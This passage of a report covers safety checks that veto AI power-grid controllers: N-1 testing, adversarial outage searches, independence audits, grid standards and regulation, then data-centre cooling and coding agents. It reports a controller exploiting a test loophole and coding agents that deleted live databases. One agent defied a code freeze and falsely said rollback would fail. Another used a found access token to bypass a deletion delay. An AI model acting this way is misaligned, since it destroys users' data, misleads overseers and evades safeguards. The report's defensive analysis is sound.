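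In the basic version, the agent simulates the actions in ranked order and takes the first that brings all loadings below 0.9. If none does, it does nothing. In the N-1 version, it simulates each of the ten highest-ranked actions on the intact grid and after the loss of each line. It chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If all ten would leave an overload after some outage, it chooses the one with the lowest loading on the intact grid.

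The N-1 calculation therefore ranks actions but does not veto them. It also leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascade on this grid. Because the agent acts only at loadings above 0.9, it can fail to act when the grid is insecure. In the three-bus example, the cheapest dispatch fails the N-1 check, but its highest loading is only 0.63, so the agent would not act.

The researchers tested both versions on 52 simulated weeks, each repeated with 20 random seeds. The contest's scoring gives 0 for doing nothing and 80 for completing every episode.

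| | Without N-1 | With N-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43.84 | 44.43 |
| Median survival, out of 2,016 steps | 1,293 | 1,299 |

Median survival rises by half an hour in a week. The gain in score is about half its standard error if the runs are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Hassouna and colleagues showed that the N-1 version beat several other agents by a statistically significant margin, but they did not test it against the same agent without N-1.

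They give no computing times. Simulating the outage of 185 of the 186 lines for each of ten candidates takes 1,850 simulations per decision. At Manoharan's figure of 12 milliseconds per simulation for a 300-bus grid, one processor would need about 22 seconds, which would fit into a five-minute step.

In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) instead removed in advance every switching action that would leave a busbar connected to only one line, because losing that line would cut off any generator or consumers on the busbar. For example, a substation with four lines and one load has 16 distinct arrangements across two busbars. One leaves the load with no line and eight leave a busbar with a single line, so seven remain. On a 14-bus grid, this reduced the actions from 178 to 73.

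This rule takes no computing time during operation. If a substation has no acceptable way to divide its connections, they all stay on one busbar. But the rule checks only that equipment stays connected, so the remaining lines may still be overloaded after an outage.

Unplanned outages remained very difficult for the agents. On the 14-bus grid, an agent that always chose the action with the lowest simulated peak loading survived 96 per cent of the steps when there were no unplanned outages, but only 7.7 per cent when there were. Some of the learned agents did much better, although their results varied widely between training runs. De Mol and colleagues compared the number of restricted and unrestricted actions, but not how long agents survived with each set, so the effect of the restriction itself is unknown.

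### Searching for the most damaging outages

If only a few outages are dangerous, random tests may miss them. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained a second neural network to find them. This adversary could disconnect a line every 50 steps, and it received a higher reward when the grid controller did worse. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 864, that two contest-winning agents survived. The agents ran on different grids, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

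| Outages | KAIST agent | PARL agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 44 | 155 |
| Chosen by the trained adversary | 35 | 7 |

Random outages made the PARL agent look much better than it was. An adversary trained against one agent could also harm others. For example, an adversary trained against the KAIST agent cut another agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, so testers don't always need access to a controller's internals to find its weaknesses.

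Pan and colleagues then retrained the KAIST agent against the adversary. The retrained agent completed every test without attacks. Under attack, it survived 333 steps, up from 46, but it still failed well before the end of a typical episode.

An adversarial test can reveal only failures caused by the attacks its designers allow. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) describes an opponent that could disconnect only lines subject to maintenance, to keep a contest from becoming too difficult. Pan and colleagues left out lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Such limits make sense when training an agent, but a safety test should list the excluded lines, since they may be the most dangerous to lose.

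On a small grid, testers can try every combination of a few line outages. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested a 14-bus grid from each of the 21,699 possible sets of one to five initial line outages. An opponent then kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. With their agent in control, the grid survived an average of 95.1 out of 100 steps after one initial outage and 99.1 after five. Without an agent, the averages were 70.2 and 0.9.

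The grid has 20 lines, so an average of 95.1 could mean that the agent survived all 100 steps after 19 of the losses but collapsed within two steps of the twentieth. That grid would fail an N-1 test. The agent also did better after five losses than after one, which is odd, and testers should find out why before trusting the result.

Larger grids have too many combinations to test them all, so testers have to search selectively. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for the worst set of simultaneous outages in each of many grid states and train a controller against them. Engineers could test a veto layer in the same way, by rewarding an adversary for finding situations where the layer approves an action and the grid then collapses.

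A controller may also exploit the rules of the test. In the contest that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, the simulator cancelled an attack on a region if any of the region's attackable lines was already disconnected. Their controller kept one such line open in each region to block attacks. This cut the number of attacks over the 764 weeks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of weeks completed from 679 to 706. The researchers disclosed the tactic and measured its effect, but a learned controller could find a similar loophole without anyone noticing. The tactic would not work on a real grid, where lightning can still strike a region that already has a line out of service. Test results should therefore include the number of outages the grid faced.

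### How many successful runs are enough

The shielded hierarchical controller survived all 20 of Malik's stressed episodes. If the true chance of collapse in each episode is p, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no collapse in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. The highest collapse rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

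For 20 episodes, p is 0.139. The controller could collapse after one forced outage in seven and still have a 5 per cent chance of passing the whole test. Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs:

| Episodes without a collapse | Collapse rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Manoharan uses the same formula to decide how many randomly chosen outages to check. 45 checks without a violation are enough to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is at most 5 per cent.

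The calculation assumes that the test episodes are a fair sample of the conditions the controller will meet. Tests on a thousand mild days provide little evidence about performance in a storm. Episodes that share the same demand pattern and differ only in their random seeds also provide less information than the same number of independent episodes.

Testing repeatedly on the same scenarios also weakens the evidence, because designers keep whatever happens to work on them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues evaluated 14 versions of their controller on 208 validation scenarios and reserved another 208 for a final test. The final version completed 184 of the first set and 189 of the second, but its score, which also counts operating costs and renewable energy use, fell from 72.93 to 64.39. They have not yet found the cause.

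The 19 failures in the final test mean that the simulated grid collapsed in about 9 per cent of the weeks tested. Contest organisers make their scenarios unusually hard, so this rate doesn't predict how often a real grid would fail. But it does show that a leading contest entry is still far from the reliability a transmission grid needs.

### From recorded data to the control room

All of these results come from simulation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. Engineers can narrow this gap in stages, starting with tests that can't harm anyone.

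Engineers can begin with historical replay, giving the controller and the check recorded grid states from several years, including storms and near misses. If the check refuses dispatches that operators ran safely and that passed their own N-1 calculations, it may have the wrong limits or too large a margin. Replay also shows how long the calculations take on a full-sized grid and what the check does when readings are missing. When the controller chooses an action that operators didn't take, the recorded flows no longer apply, and engineers have to simulate what would have followed.

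In that simulation, the model that represents the real grid should differ from the model inside the check. Malik's shield predicted the effect of each action with the same simulator that then carried it out, so the test could not show how the shield would perform with a wrong line rating or network map. Engineers can introduce such errors deliberately, for example by marking a disconnected line as connected, changing a line's rating or delaying measurements. They can then record whether the check detects the error and whether it approves any unsafe actions.

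The choice of measurement errors matters as much as the choice of outages. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, altered the measurements that a learned agent received on a 14-bus grid without changing the grid itself. With random errors, such as missing readings, the agent usually survived for more than 90 per cent of its normal time. When a trained adversary chose the errors and their timing, it survived for less than 30 per cent of that time. Tests of a veto layer should corrupt the check's measurements as well as the controller's, and should include errors that reach both at once, since the two may share a state estimator.

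The next stage is a hardware-in-the-loop trial, in which real relays, controllers and communication equipment exchange signals with a computer that simulates the grid in real time. Engineers can cut a communication link, or trip a breaker while the check is still calculating, without putting customers at risk. These trials can reveal delays and faulty connections between systems, such as the faulty connection that made every action arrive one step late in the microgrid experiment by Damare and colleagues. Because the trials run in real time, engineers can test far fewer situations than in ordinary simulation.

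Software that works on one computer system can also fail on another. In their own tests, Krame Kadurha and colleagues had the controller recalculate its outage factors whenever the network changed. On the contest's platform, the same code read the network from a part of the software that the platform never updated, so it kept using the factors for the original network. The controller still completed most of its scenarios, so engineers could not have found the fault from the completion rate alone. They need to compare the intermediate calculations on both systems as well as the final results.

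In the last stage, the controller and the check run on live data in the control room, but only advise the operators. Engineers can see how often the check would have refused an action and whether the operators agree. They also find data errors that nobody thought to inject in earlier tests.

But while people still run the grid, the controller's decisions do not affect the conditions it meets. Manoharan simulated how a change in dispatch can alter those conditions. On a heavily loaded 300-bus grid, replacing a simple dispatch rule with a cheaper dispatch that ignored N-1 limits raised the share of outages that would cause an overload from 30 to 61 per cent. A screening rule calibrated on the old dispatch then skipped too many dangerous outages. They made up 16.6 per cent of all the outages it skipped, above the target of 15 per cent. Random checks under the new dispatch reduced that figure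 to 4.3 per cent, but the software had to run the full model on 84 per cent of the outages.

Advisory running is also too slow to reveal rare failures. By the same reasoning as for the 20 episodes, at 95 per cent confidence, a year without a serious error is compatible with an average of three a year. To show that such errors happen less than once in ten years on average, operators would need about 30 years without one.

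## Keeping the check independent of the controller and up to date

A safety check can pass every test and still become unreliable later. A technician may connect it to the controller's data feed to save money, or the grid may change while the check's limits stay the same. The owner therefore has to find out what the controller and the check share, and keep reviewing both while they are in service.

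### Auditing what the two systems share

An auditor can ask whether a single fault in any of six items could affect both the controller and the check.

| Item | What to ask | What one fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Do both use the same meters or state estimator? | A bad reading hides an overload from both |
| Grid model | Do both take the network map, line ratings and contingency list from one database? | A wrong rating loosens the same limit in both |
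| Software supplier | Do both contain the same power-flow code or receive the same updates? | A faulty update corrupts both calculations |
| Network | Can the check still refuse an action if the controller's network fails? | A blocked link stops the refusal from arriving |
| Power supply | Does the check have its own battery? | The check shuts down while the last command stays in force |
| Settings | Who can change the check's limits, and who has to agree? | Staff under pressure to cut costs raise an inconvenient limit |

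In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) used theories of industrial accidents to examine proposals for AI controllers in microgrids. One warning sign they take from those theories is the common-mode connection, a component that serves several functions. A control room's state estimator is one if both the controller and the check depend on it. They argue that designers usually assess an AI system in isolation and so miss dangers from its interaction with other equipment.

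A controller and a check bought from different companies may still contain the same code. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries. It advises infrastructure owners to ask suppliers for a list of the software components in each product, and for details of any AI models inside it and where they run. An auditor could compare the lists for the controller and the check to look for shared components.

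Control over the settings is the easiest item to separate. A strict limit makes dispatch more expensive every day, while its benefit may not appear for years, so the people responsible for costs should not be able to change it alone. Attackers have also targeted protection relays, which is another reason to require a second person's approval.

### One wrong rating

Suppose a clerk enters the limit of line 1-2 on the three-bus grid as 180 MW instead of 80 MW, and the controller and the check both read it from the same database. The controller proposes the cheapest dispatch, with all 150 MW coming from bus 1. The check predicts that losing line 1-3 would put 150 MW on line 1-2, and it approves the dispatch because this is below 180 MW.

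Comparing the predicted flows with meter readings would not reveal the error, because the network map is right and every reading matches. If line 1-3 fails, line 1-2 will carry nearly twice its real limit. A check with its own table of ratings would have blocked the dispatch. The owner could also compare the check's table with the controller's every night and use the lower rating wherever they differ.

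Shared faults become more important as the check improves. Suppose the controller makes a decision every five minutes and proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses one dangerous action in 100. If these errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 decisions, or about once a year. Now suppose an input shared by the controller and the check is wrong for 53 minutes a year, and every decision made during that time is dangerous and approved. That adds about 10.6 dangerous approvals a year. Halving the check's own error rate would then reduce the yearly total only from about 11.6 to 11.1.

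### What separation costs

Fully separating the two systems would require a second set of meters, communication links and state-estimation software, plus a second grid model that staff would have to update whenever a line goes out for maintenance. If staff record 20 network changes a day in each model and make a mistake in one entry out of 200, a new mismatch between the models will appear about every five days. Some of these mismatches will make the check refuse commands needlessly, and operators may start to ignore it.

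Owners can start by giving the check its own settings, ratings and contingency lists, which requires little new equipment. They could then connect it directly to meters on the few lines whose loss would do the most damage. A complete second state estimator is harder to justify, particularly if both estimators would use the same meters.

North American planning rules suggest another way to save money. NERC's standard TPL-001 requires planners to study what would happen if a fault occurred and an unduplicated part of the protection system failed to work. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*, a presentation about a NERC working group, lists the parts that count:

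- a single relay with no comparably fast alternative
- a single communication system that the relays need in order to clear a fault at normal speed
- a single battery supply at the substation
- a single control circuit between that supply and the breaker's trip coil

The standard makes an exception for a single communication system or battery supply if equipment monitors it and reports problems to a control centre. Monitoring shortens the time a failure stays hidden, though it does not prevent the failure. The owner of a veto layer could likewise either duplicate each shared item or install an alarm that reports its failure. An alarm would not be enough for the line rating in the example, because a wrong number in a database would not trigger it.

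### The upkeep that grids require

Several NERC standards require owners to keep protection working after they have installed it.

| Standard | Subject | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-004 | Misoperations | Investigate breaker operations and correct the causes of misoperations |
| PRC-005 | Maintenance | Test relays, batteries, communication links and trip circuits at fixed intervals |
| PRC-027 | Coordination | Review settings regularly and resolve conflicts with neighbouring owners |
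| PRC-023 | Loadability | Keep relays from tripping on heavy load |
| PRC-024 | Conventional generators | Set protection so that it does not trip during brief disturbances |
| PRC-029 | Solar, wind and battery plants | Stay connected through brief disturbances |
| PRC-030 | Solar, wind and battery plants | Investigate unexpected changes in output |

According to the working-group presentation, PRC-030, PRC-029 and the current version of PRC-024 took effect on 1 October 2026.

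Under PRC-004, an owner has 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether its protection system misoperated. Once the owner finds the cause, it has 60 days to write a plan to correct the problem, or to explain why a correction is impossible or would not help. In the plan, the owner must also consider whether its other protection systems could have the same defect. An operator who finds that a veto layer approved a dangerous action should likewise consider whether every other site running the software could have the same defect.

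These reviews depend on accurate reports. When about 6 per cent of operations in its region were misoperations, MRO first reviewed its data with the owners to correct inconsistent classifications. According to Bernhagen, it then met individually with the owners responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the region's misoperations over five years.

PRC-005 requires owners to test most relays at least every six years, or every 12 years for digital relays that monitor themselves and report their own failures. Common types of substation battery need an inspection every four months. For a veto layer, the equivalent test is to submit a proposal that it must refuse, such as 120 MW from bus 1 on the three-bus grid, while a separate switch prevents any command from reaching the generators. Software makes this easy enough to do every day.

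Under PRC-027, owners must either repeat their coordination studies at least every six years, or check the fault current at least that often and repeat the study if the current has changed by 15 per cent or more. In the earlier example of a relay and its backup, a 15 per cent rise, from 2,000 to 2,300 A, reduces the margin between them from 0.30 to 0.24 seconds. The 15 per cent threshold therefore lets owners catch the problem while most of the margin remains, if they check the current in time. Six years may be too long between checks on a grid where developers are adding solar farms and data centres quickly.

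A learned controller may change far more often than the grid does. After retraining, it may propose actions that no earlier version proposed, so the owner should repeat the adversarial and replay tests before each new version goes into service. PRC-030 is the closest model among these standards, because it covers plants' control systems as well as their relays. It requires owners to explain unexpected behaviour even when no protective device has failed.

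The standards can fall behind the equipment they cover. PRC-019, which coordinates generators' protection with their voltage controls, was written mainly for conventional generators. According to the working-group presentation, two drafts extending it to other types failed with 39 and 44 per cent approval. A revision of PRC-005, meant partly to clarify which protective functions inside generators' control systems need testing, received 35 per cent approval.

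### When the controller leans on the check

Training can unintentionally weaken the protection. Suppose engineers train a controller on the three-bus grid with the check switched on, and the check reduces any proposal above 80 MW for bus 1 to 80 MW. Proposals of 80, 120 and 150 MW all lead to the same dispatch, which costs $5,100 an hour. If the training score depends only on that cost, all three earn the same score, so training does not discourage the controller from proposing an insecure 150 MW, and it may do so every time. If the check then fails for a single interval, the insecure dispatch goes straight to the generators.

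One of Malik's results weakly fits this pattern. On the large grid, the simple agent's peak loading was slightly higher with the shield than without it, but a difference this small could have other causes.

Engineers can discourage the controller from relying on the check by penalizing every correction during training. With a penalty of $10 per megawatt, a proposal of 120 MW would score as if it cost $5,500, so the controller would learn to propose 80 MW. But the controller is learning the check's limit, which may differ from the grid's. If the check wrongly allows 90 MW on line 1-2, the controller will learn to propose 90 MW from bus 1 and 60 MW from bus 2, for $4,800 an hour. The check will allow this, and losing line 1-3 will then overload line 1-2.

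Refusal counts are still a useful warning sign. If a check normally refuses three actions a day and the refusals are independent, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in two and a half years. In practice, refusals cluster on hot afternoons and during storms, so operators should compare each day with earlier days of similar demand and weather. Even then, a change in the count can have several causes:

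| Change | Harmless causes | Dangerous causes |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals | Heavier demand, more lines out for maintenance | The controller has started to rely on the check or no longer suits the grid |
| Fewer refusals | Milder weather, a better controller | Someone has loosened a limit, the check has lost its data, or the controller exploits a gap |

A fall in the refusal count deserves as much attention as a rise. Operators should also record the size of each correction and how close the approved actions came to the limit. In the 90 MW example, the refusal count would be zero, but every approved dispatch would be exactly at the check's limit. To measure reliance on the check directly, engineers can simulate the controller without it on recorded grid states and count how often the grid becomes insecure.

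### Relays that adapt or learn

Changes in the grid create some of the pressure to make the protective layer more complex. A conventional generator can feed several times its rated current into a short circuit. An inverter limits its current to protect its electronics, often to little more than the rated value, so a fault may look much like ordinary load.

For example, a microgrid line might have an overcurrent relay with a pickup of 400 A and a time multiplier of 0.1. While the microgrid is connected to the main grid, a fault draws 2,000 A and the relay trips in 0.43 seconds. When the microgrid runs alone, its inverters, which are rated at 300 A, can supply no more than 360 A, so the relay never starts its timer. Lowering the pickup to 330 A would make it trip, but only after about eight seconds.

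An adaptive relay stores several groups of settings and switches between them when the grid changes. With the settings for a microgrid running alone, the relay might trip on low voltage as well as high current. Engineers can check each group by hand, but the relay also depends on a signal that identifies the grid's state. If that signal is wrong while the microgrid is connected, the relay could apply the 330 A setting and disconnect a healthy line carrying 350 A.

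Coordination also becomes harder. If ten relays each have four groups of settings and always switch together, engineers have four combinations to check, but if any relay might fail to switch, they have 4^10, or more than a million.

A relay with a trained neural network could go further and recognise faults from current and voltage patterns that no simple threshold captures. CISA says that suppliers increasingly build AI into operational devices, and that some local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies. Gazos and colleagues suggest that a controller that adapts to new conditions might improve safety by stopping one failure from automatically leading to the next. They also warn that such a controller makes interactions between components more complex, because its response to each input isn't fixed in advance.

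The main argument against a learned relay is that it is much harder to test. An overcurrent relay that trips in one second at 800 A will trip sooner at 1,000 A, because its formula guarantees a shorter delay at a higher current, so a few measurements confirm the whole curve. A neural network has no such guarantee unless its designers build one in, so it could respond correctly at 800 and 1,000 A and fail at 900 A. If a manufacturer installs the same network in thousands of relays, they could all fail in the same way during the same disturbance, as the data centres in Virginia disconnected together.

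When a simple rule can't detect a fault, engineers can often use another fixed rule instead. A differential relay would measure 360 A entering the microgrid line and none leaving it, and could trip at once without needing a high fault current. Its communication channel costs money and can fail, but engineers can still test the relay against a known threshold. It makes sense to try such rules first. Where they are not enough, a learned function could choose among settings that engineers have approved, with a slower fixed relay as backup.

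### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including risk management, human oversight and automatic logging. One such class covers AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one that either

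- has the intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property, or
- would endanger them if it failed.

Systems used only for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. They postponed the duties as follows:

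| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under listed EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use on the first two dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendments don't specify whether retraining a grid controller on new data would count as a significant design change.

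The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists anomaly detection for monitoring grid stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not demand forecasting where other systems handle the core safety functions. It also says the electricity category applies only if the organisation using the system is a designated critical entity under a separate EU directive.

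The boundary is not always clear. The European Commission also describes an anomaly detector for grid data that has no direct safety function, because a human operator checks its results. The Commission accepts that errors in a human-supervised tool for forecasting grid imbalances could affect grid stability, but does not class the tool as high-risk because its link to any harm is indirect. The draft guidelines date from May 2026, two months before the new definition, so the final version may classify these tools differently.

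A conventional relay would normally fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A learned relay would be a clear candidate for the high-risk class, since its purpose is to prevent damage. A learned dispatch controller is harder to classify, because its purpose is to cut costs but its failure could black out a city if nothing else stopped it. An owner who argues that a separate check would contain the failure needs evidence that the check is separate, which the audit can provide.

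### What CISA advises

CISA says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology (the systems that monitor and control physical equipment). One reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information. The same guidance allows small predictive models in local controllers, so it doesn't rule out learned relays. CISA also expects that anomaly detection could replace some fixed safety thresholds as operators gain experience, which would bring back the testing problem.

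When AI controls equipment directly, CISA advises owners to keep a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to plan how to bypass the AI. Manual operation works as a fallback only if staff can still do it, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. Operators would therefore need to run the grid without the learned controller occasionally.

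### Records of what the AI did

After an incident, investigators need to know whether the controller proposed a bad action, the check missed it, or the equipment failed to carry out a good one. CISA recommends keeping timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Without a separate identity, a breaker command from the controller could look like one from an operator.

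For a controller with a veto layer, each record should contain:

- the grid state and network map that each system used
- the versions of the controller, the check and its settings
- the proposed action and the check's prediction
- the decision, and the command that reached the equipment
- any human override, with the person's name

A controller that acts every five minutes and records one megabyte per decision would produce about 105 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The recorders' clocks also have to be synchronised. Investigators of the 2003 blackout struggled to put events in order because many recorders were not synchronised, so the joint task force recommended synchronising them.

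Investigators can recalculate a fixed check's decision from its inputs and settings and see which limit it applied. A learned controller's record shows what it did but not necessarily why. Tools exist for explaining such decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology. Some systems, including most language models, can also give different outputs for the same input, so the log has to preserve the original output.

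The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and it requires the organisations supplying and using them to retain the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a power grid. If engineers discover during a test done every six years that a sensor has been giving wrong readings, they will want to know which decisions it affected, and those may go back years.

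## Deciding whether the separation suits other AI systems

Power grids are unusually well suited to fixed safety checks. A line in danger carries too much current, a cheap sensor can measure it, and engineers know roughly how much the line can take. Other AI systems act on databases, computer networks and people, where there may be no comparable measure of danger. Anyone who wants to copy the grid's separation of safety checks from the controller should first compare the new system with the grid on seven conditions.

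| Condition | How the grid meets it | Where the grid falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows in measurable quantities | Current, voltage and frequency | A wrong network map can hide the danger |
| The limits are known | Line ratings and relay settings | Some settings are outdated or unreported |
| Credible failures can be listed | The contingency list | Several losses can share one cause |
| A safe fallback exists | The last approved dispatch | After a failure, every option may break a limit |
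| Refusals are affordable | A secure dispatch costs somewhat more | In an emergency, a refusal can cause an outage |
| Actions can be undone | Operators can reclose a line | They can't restore burnt equipment |
| Failures can be isolated | Breakers cut off a fault | Some trips start a cascade |

The grid meets none of these conditions perfectly, so another system needn't either. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a check that misses one bad action in a hundred may be good enough if an owner can easily undo the action, but if nobody can, the check has to detect the danger in advance, which requires both a measurement and a limit.

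### What grid operators can undo and contain

Most commands on a grid are easy to reverse. Suppose a controller needlessly moves 10 MW from a $20/MWh generator to a $50/MWh generator. The next dispatch can move it back five minutes later, after the mistake has cost $25. A relay that trips a healthy line also often does little harm, because the line can reclose automatically within a second.

Reversing a command does not always undo its effects. Opening a breaker too late does not repair a transformer that has already burned, and reclosing one does not revive a patient who died when their home ventilator lost power. Operators also can't restart a collapsed grid by reversing the last command. They have to start power stations that can run without outside supply, energise lines one section at a time and reconnect customers only as fast as generation allows. This took about 16 hours in Spain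 in 2025.

An action is therefore reversible only until it causes its first permanent harm. Operators have 15 minutes to act on the overloaded line in the three-bus example, but they have no time to act on a short circuit, so a relay has to do it for them. For any AI system, it matters how long a bad action can still be reversed and whether a person or a device can notice it in that time.

Failures on a grid also tend to stay local, since most misoperations disconnect only one line or generator. Cascades are the exception, and they cause the worst losses. CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening*, an opinion piece, uses the 2003 blackout to argue that AI developers concentrate on preventing failures and neglect ways to isolate them. It argues that grids should be built so that a local software failure physically cannot black out a whole coast. Real grids don't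 meet that standard, because the lines that let neighbouring regions share power also let disturbances spread.

Every copy of a program also has the same flaws, so distance does not protect the copies as it protects one power station from a fire at another. If a million people use the same model, a request that defeats its safeguards for one of them will probably work for the rest.

Four kinds of AI system show how much the conditions can vary.

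| System | What a fixed rule can measure | What it misses | Can anyone recall the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Temperatures, flows and equipment settings | Hot spots between sensors, wrong readings | Usually, within minutes |
| Coding agent with a database | The type of command, its target and the permissions used | Whether the task called for the command | Yes, if there is a delay or a backup |
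| Agent that sends data or publishes software | Destination, volume and spending | What the content will do | Rarely, once someone has copied it |
| Chatbot | Words and known passages | What the reader will do with the answer | No |

### Data-centre cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI company DeepMind used to control cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the same interval as grid dispatch, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently, applies limits written by the operators and picks the most efficient action left. The data centre's local control system then checks that action against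 its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI breaks a limit, the system moves smoothly to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time. Google gave up some savings for safety by restricting the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Even so, the average improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later.

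This design meets nearly all seven conditions. Temperature is measurable, equipment makers publish limits, and the old control rules, which had already cooled the buildings for years, serve as a fallback. Refusing an action uses only some extra electricity.

A fixed rule can still miss an overheated server rack if it checks only the average temperature. If nine racks are at 24 degrees and a tenth is at 44, the average is 26, which looks safe. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes newer research that checks temperatures rack by rack instead of assuming they are uniform.

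The check also has to act before the room overheats. Suppose a cooling failure raises the temperature by one degree a minute and the servers shut down after a rise of ten degrees. Software that acts every five minutes gets at most two chances to respond, while a local controller that reads its sensors every second gets 600. The local check should therefore be able to start the fallback without waiting for the cloud.

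Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system refused an action or returned to the old rules. Their results show that learned control and fixed limits worked together, but not how much of the safety came from the limits.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later trials of similar arrangements on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The trials separated limits on the software's own settings from limits on room temperature. Software can guarantee that a setting stays within its limit, such as the lowest permitted water temperature, but it can only predict future room temperatures, so the researchers added a cautious margin and returned control to the existing system when no safe action remained. The survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since its neural networks may only make predictions for an ordinary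 optimiser. The distinction makes little difference to a veto layer, which tests the command regardless of its source.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a production data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one and testing controllers in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the site, before using them. Such a test can pass a dangerous controller if the simulation shares the safety check's errors. The 2026 review concludes that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms, so even for cooling, the case most like a grid, there is little operating experience to compare with the grid's.

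### A coding agent with access to a database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that a "code and action freeze" was in force and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

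The freeze was an instruction to the agent rather than a check on it, because it did not block the agent's commands from reaching the database. A grid operator would have about the same protection if they asked the dispatch software to respect a line's limit but installed no relay and ran no N-1 calculation.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Owners therefore need a way to find out what they can recover without asking the system that did the damage.

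Replit responded by automatically separating the databases that developers experiment on from those that customers use. It also improved its rollback tools and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is a good fixed rule because it doesn't depend on judging individual commands. An agent without access to the customers' database can't delete it, even if it badly misreads its task.

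A rule that covers only one route can be bypassed, as a second case shows. In April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The database was on servers run by the cloud company Railway, whose website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The agent instead found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer and sent the deletion straight to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out at once.

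According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token had the broadest access Railway offers, although narrower tokens existed, and the same command also made the backups appear to be gone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups.

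Substation interlocks avoid this weakness because they block the switch itself, whatever route the command took. Railway's delay originally applied to only one way of requesting a deletion, but it now applies however the deletion is requested.

The value of delaying a deletion depends on whether staff notice the mistake before the delay ends. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day and one in 10,000 deletes something important, which happens about every 20 days. If staff notice 95 per cent of these deletions within a 48-hour delay, one becomes permanent about every 400 days. A backup that saves nine out of ten of the remaining cases would reduce this to about once in 11 years, if the backup fails independently. A command that removes the database and its backups together would undo most of that gain.

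A fixed rule can also limit how many records a command affects. A limit of 100 would have stopped an agent from deleting Lemkin's roughly 2,400 records at once, but not from deleting them in 24 batches. The owner would also need a daily limit. Neither limit would catch an agent that entered a wrong price in a few records every day. Each change would look like ordinary work, and by the time anyone noticed, the backups would contain the wrong prices too.

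### An agent that can send data or publish software

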